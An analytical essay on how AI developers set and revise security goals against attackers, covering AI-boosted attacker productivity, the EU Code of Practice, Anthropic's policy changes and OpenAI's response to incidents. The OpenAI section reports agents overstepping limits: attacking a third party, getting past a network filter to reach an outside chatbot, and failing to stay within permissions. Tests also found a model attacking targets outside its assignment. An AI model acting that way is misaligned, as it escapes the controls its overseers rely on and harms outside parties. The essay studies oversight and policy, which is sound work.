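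Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* describes a later Anthropic report on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. The company had caught users ranging from sellers of spyware to state-sponsored propagandists. Only one of the published cases, which concerned distillation, involved Fable or Mythos, its most powerful models. This suggests that attackers were still getting by with weaker models than the best available. The cases don't show how common AI-assisted attacks are, because Anthropic chose them for being notable.

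In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% time horizon. This horizon is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. At that rate, it grows about 2.7 times in six months and about sevenfold in a year. A sevenfold increase in the horizon does not mean that a criminal gang using the model becomes seven times as productive.

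The institute also tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated environment, with OpenAI's filters for cyberattacks switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its assignment through their software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures reflect both a model's ability to carry out such attacks and its tendency to attempt them unprompted, so they don't measure how often a criminal who requested one would succeed. Testing without filters is still the right way to assess the risk from theft, because a stolen copy of the model wouldn't have them.

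OpenAI reached a similar view of Astra's abilities. In February 2026 it had treated a model as "High" risk for cyberattacks for the first time, as a precaution. On 1 September, less than seven months later, it made Astra its first model at the "Critical" level. It limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced requests. A designation like this bears on security goals because Astra became more worth stealing, and anyone who stole it would become a more capable attacker against every other developer.

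### What ten people can do with AI

An operation at RAND's OC3 level involves ten experienced professionals for several months, or 60 person-months if "several" means six. An OC4 operation involves 100 people for a year, or 1,200 person-months, which is 20 times as much labour.

Suppose AI makes each attacker eight times as productive. This figure is an assumption, but it lies within the range from the espionage campaign. It also fits the Hacktron break-in at OpenAI, where three people did in under three days what one of them thought would have taken him two to three months alone. That is a gain of roughly seven to ten times per person, based on a single job and his own estimate.

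| Assumed gain from AI | Work that ten people do in six months | Share of the labour in an OC4 operation | People needed for ordinary OC3 work in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 person-months | 5% | 10 |
| 8 times | 480 person-months | 40% | 2 |
| 20 times | 1,200 person-months | 100% | 1 |

With an eightfold gain, two criminals could do the work of a syndicate, so many more groups would reach OC3 strength. A syndicate with the same gain would still fall short of OC4, even in labour. Closing the labour gap would take a twentyfold gain, and the syndicate would still lack the state's intercepted communications, legal cover and spies. AI helps a great deal with finding and exploiting software flaws, but hardly at all with getting a candidate hired or ordering a supplier to cooperate. RAND's ratings for zero-days probably need revising first, and those for military takeover can wait.

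A developer can prevent some of this confusion by specifying in its goal which tools the attackers have. "Ten professionals with $1 million and six months" could mean ten people with the tools of 2024 or ten people with the best AI model they can get. If the goal specifies the best available model, it becomes stricter as models improve, and the developer has to repeat its simulated attacks with the new tools. The developer can keep meeting a goal that specifies 2024 tools even while real gangs with newer ones get past its defences.

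### Do defenders gain as much?

AI also helps defenders. They can use it to search their own source code, which outsiders usually can't see, and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered that number typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. The company is also using Claude to help write replacements for software it now gets from outside, which would leave fewer suppliers for an attacker to compromise.

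A frontier developer can also use its best model before attackers can. OpenAI could use Astra to search its own systems for flaws while the public version refused to help with advanced attacks. This lead is temporary, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, but a developer could fix many flaws in that time.

The weakness of this argument is that an attacker needs only a few flaws. If Anthropic's 18,000 issues were 99% of the total, about 180 would remain, and Anthropic wouldn't know which were serious. Defenders also have to install fixes without breaking anything, while an attacker can keep trying after a failure. Better code also doesn't stop an attacker from bribing an engineer. AI may well favour defenders in the long run, but a developer shouldn't assume so when it decides whether to revise its goal. It can give its testers the AI tools attackers have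 and see whether they get further than last year's team did.

### Who decides on a change, and who hears about it

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promises to record what changed and to publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

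The Risk Report normally needs approval only from the chief executive and the same officer, who tell the board and the trust afterwards. The report now contains the list of attackers that used to be in the policy. If the list were still in the policy, Anthropic would need the board's approval to remove criminal gangs from it. Now the two executives could usually make that change themselves, and the public would find out when they published the next report.

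Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives the security and safety targets that the company has met or substantially changed, with their original wording and deadlines, so anyone can check whether a target became easier.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets some minimum rules for revision in the EU. A developer must reassess its whole safety framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe the framework is no longer adequate, for example because its security measures have become, or are likely to become, much less effective. An increase in attackers' capabilities would be a good reason to believe this.

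The developer states its Security Goal in the Model Report, where it also explains why the model's risks are acceptable. It must list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, so it can define in advance what would trigger an update. A developer might write that its explanation depends on no gang of ten being able to reach the model's weights, and would fail if a test team reached them. If something materially undermines the explanation, the developer must update the report.

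| Situation | What the EU Code requires |
|---|---|
| The explanation no longer holds | An updated Model Report within "a reasonable amount of time" |
| The developer's own change to a model is the cause | The update before the changed model goes on the market |
| The model is among the developer's most capable on the market | An update at least every six months, with some exceptions |
| The developer has confirmed an updated report | Access for the AI Office within five business days, or up to 15 business days later if the office sees good faith and gets an interim version |

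Every update needs a new risk assessment and a changelog that explains what changed and why. Serious incidents and near misses are grounds for an update even when they involve another company's model, if that model is similar to the developer's own. After the breach at Hugging Face, a rival of OpenAI with similar agents would have had to check whether its own explanation still held.

One of the exceptions is badly suited to security because it ignores changes in attackers' abilities. A developer can skip the six-monthly update if its model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools haven't changed since the last report, even though attackers may have improved a great deal in that time. The general duty to update still applies, but only if the developer recognises that its explanation no longer holds, whereas a fixed date would force it to check.

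The AI Office reads the changelog after the developer has changed its goal, and can then ask questions or use its powers under the AI Act. It doesn't approve the new goal in advance. The Code doesn't forbid a developer from weakening its goal, as long as the developer can still justify the remaining risk.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in under three years. The first, in September 2023, contained the commitment to pause that GovAI describes. The table lists the security changes in later versions, according to the changelog of Anthropic's current policy.

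| Version | Change to security | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Specified which attackers the ASL-3 standard covered; replaced detailed controls with outcomes; dropped protection against distillation from ASL-2 | More flexibility; models at ASL-2 weren't yet dangerous enough |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for models that help states' weapons programmes; stopped promising to define tests for the next level in advance | Capabilities don't come in neat levels |
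| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from ASL-3 | Few employees could steal the weights |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Replaced the ASL-3 text; made SL4 a recommendation to the industry | One company's restraint may achieve little if others carry on |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Changed thresholds, reporting and outside review, but not the attackers | Clearer wording and more workable reports |

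The changes in 2024 were partly a response to Anthropic's own failures. In a review of its first year, the company admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model. It then extended the interval between tests to six months, arguing that rushed tests were worse. That reason is plausible, but missing a deadline by three days is weak evidence that the company needs three more months. Readers could at least judge this for themselves, because Anthropic published the failure and the new rule together.

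The rewrite of February 2026 went much further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safety and security measures. Under the new version, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one that was as good or better. Anthropic cited the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal rules in the United States. It had hoped that other companies and lawmakers would follow its example, but wrote that they had done so only in part.

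Anthropic kept its existing protections in the rewrite but removed the rule that would have required it to build stronger ones before going further. The company now thinks lists of required controls for future models are too rigid. It prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument should address. That is a good way to write a goal, but Anthropic applied it only to its advice for the whole industry.

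In November 2026, Anthropic's practice became stricter than its policy. Mathur reports that the company raised the safety and security standards it requires before training its next generation of models, and postponed the start of that training from November to January. It moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so a six-week delay is a considerable competitive disadvantage.

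The 2023 policy would have required this kind of decision if the defences weren't ready, but Anthropic made it voluntarily. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the company's actions first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". Until then, Anthropic can reverse them more easily than it could change a written goal.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

Incidents made OpenAI act sooner than any scheduled review would have. On 20 July 2026, it found that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. This contradicted the assumption that agents in a test environment would stay there. Axios reported in August that the company would rewrite its safety rules. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and from reports by Axios, Reuters and the Press Trust of India.

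| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused part of its models' training for two weeks |
| 28 August | Began its largest planned training run, which it had kept on hold |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra to selected customers |
| 20 September | Stopped a training run after an agent got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot |
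| By 25 September | Paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models |
| 28 September | Reportedly shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions in tests |

The Associated Press linked the September pause to different incidents, in which agents had probed US government websites over the summer. Whatever caused the pause, an agent got past one of OpenAI's controls 23 days after the large training run began, so the first round of changes had evidently not been enough.

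OpenAI paused training, as a company ought to when it can't rely on its defences, probably at considerable cost. But a pause isn't a security goal, because it doesn't specify which attackers, human or artificial, the company expects to withstand once it restarts. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and OpenAI itself will decide when that condition is met. A revised goal could be more precise. For example, the company could commit to ensuring that an agent with permission to run code in a test environment can't reach the internet from it, and have outsiders test whether it can.

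### Honest correction or moved target?

Anthropic has more than once changed its promises shortly before they mattered. It excluded more insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 standard must withstand eight days before activating that standard. It removed its general commitment to pause about eight and a half months before announcing that it had crossed the threshold for automated research. It also narrowed the definition of that threshold on 8 July 2026, a week before the date by which METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed it.

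Critics say that a promise is most useful when it is hard to keep, and that a company that can rewrite it at that point was never really bound. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's February rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that Anthropic can change the new policy at any time too. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz also relays Nathan Calvin's objection that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Amodei answered Calvin with a list of sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying Mythos and supporting California's SB 53. Mowshowitz accepts that these sacrifices were substantial.

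The innocent explanation is that companies examine a promise most carefully when they are about to have to keep it. That is when engineers discover that a word is ambiguous or a requirement pointless. The July change fits this explanation fairly well. Anthropic had found the threshold hard to define, and four months later it announced that it had met the revised version, which a company trying to avoid the threshold would hardly do. (It was preparing to sell shares at the time, so it also had legal reasons to disclose.)

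Weakening a security goal can also be right. If anyone can download a better model, a developer gains little from protecting an old one against criminal syndicates. And if critics treat every weakened goal as a betrayal, the next company will promise as little as possible. So whether a goal was strengthened or weakened doesn't settle whether the change was honest, but some other facts help.

- **Whether the company was meeting the old goal.** A company that was meeting it has less reason to hide anything. One that wasn't should report the failure separately, as Anthropic did in 2024, and not let a new text take its place.
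- **Whether the reasons could turn out to be wrong.** "Few employees could steal the weights" is a claim that an auditor can check. "More flexibility" would justify almost any change.
- **Whether anyone outside the company had to agree.** A regulator or auditor with the power to refuse a change would be more convincing than the company's own board.
- **How much notice people got.** Customers, employees and governments can object to a change only if they hear about it before it takes effect.

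Advance notice is probably the easiest of these to write into a policy. A developer could promise to announce any change that removes an attacker from its goal 90 days before it takes effect, and to keep the old goal in the meantime. Changes that add an attacker could take effect at once. Under this rule, the change that Anthropic made on 14 May 2025 wouldn't have applied until 12 August, well after the release of Claude Opus 4. The company would have had to defend against the insiders it wanted to exclude, postpone the standard or the model, or admit that it was breaking its own policy for a few months. That would have been inconvenient for Anthropic, but outsiders would have learned whether it could keep its original promise.
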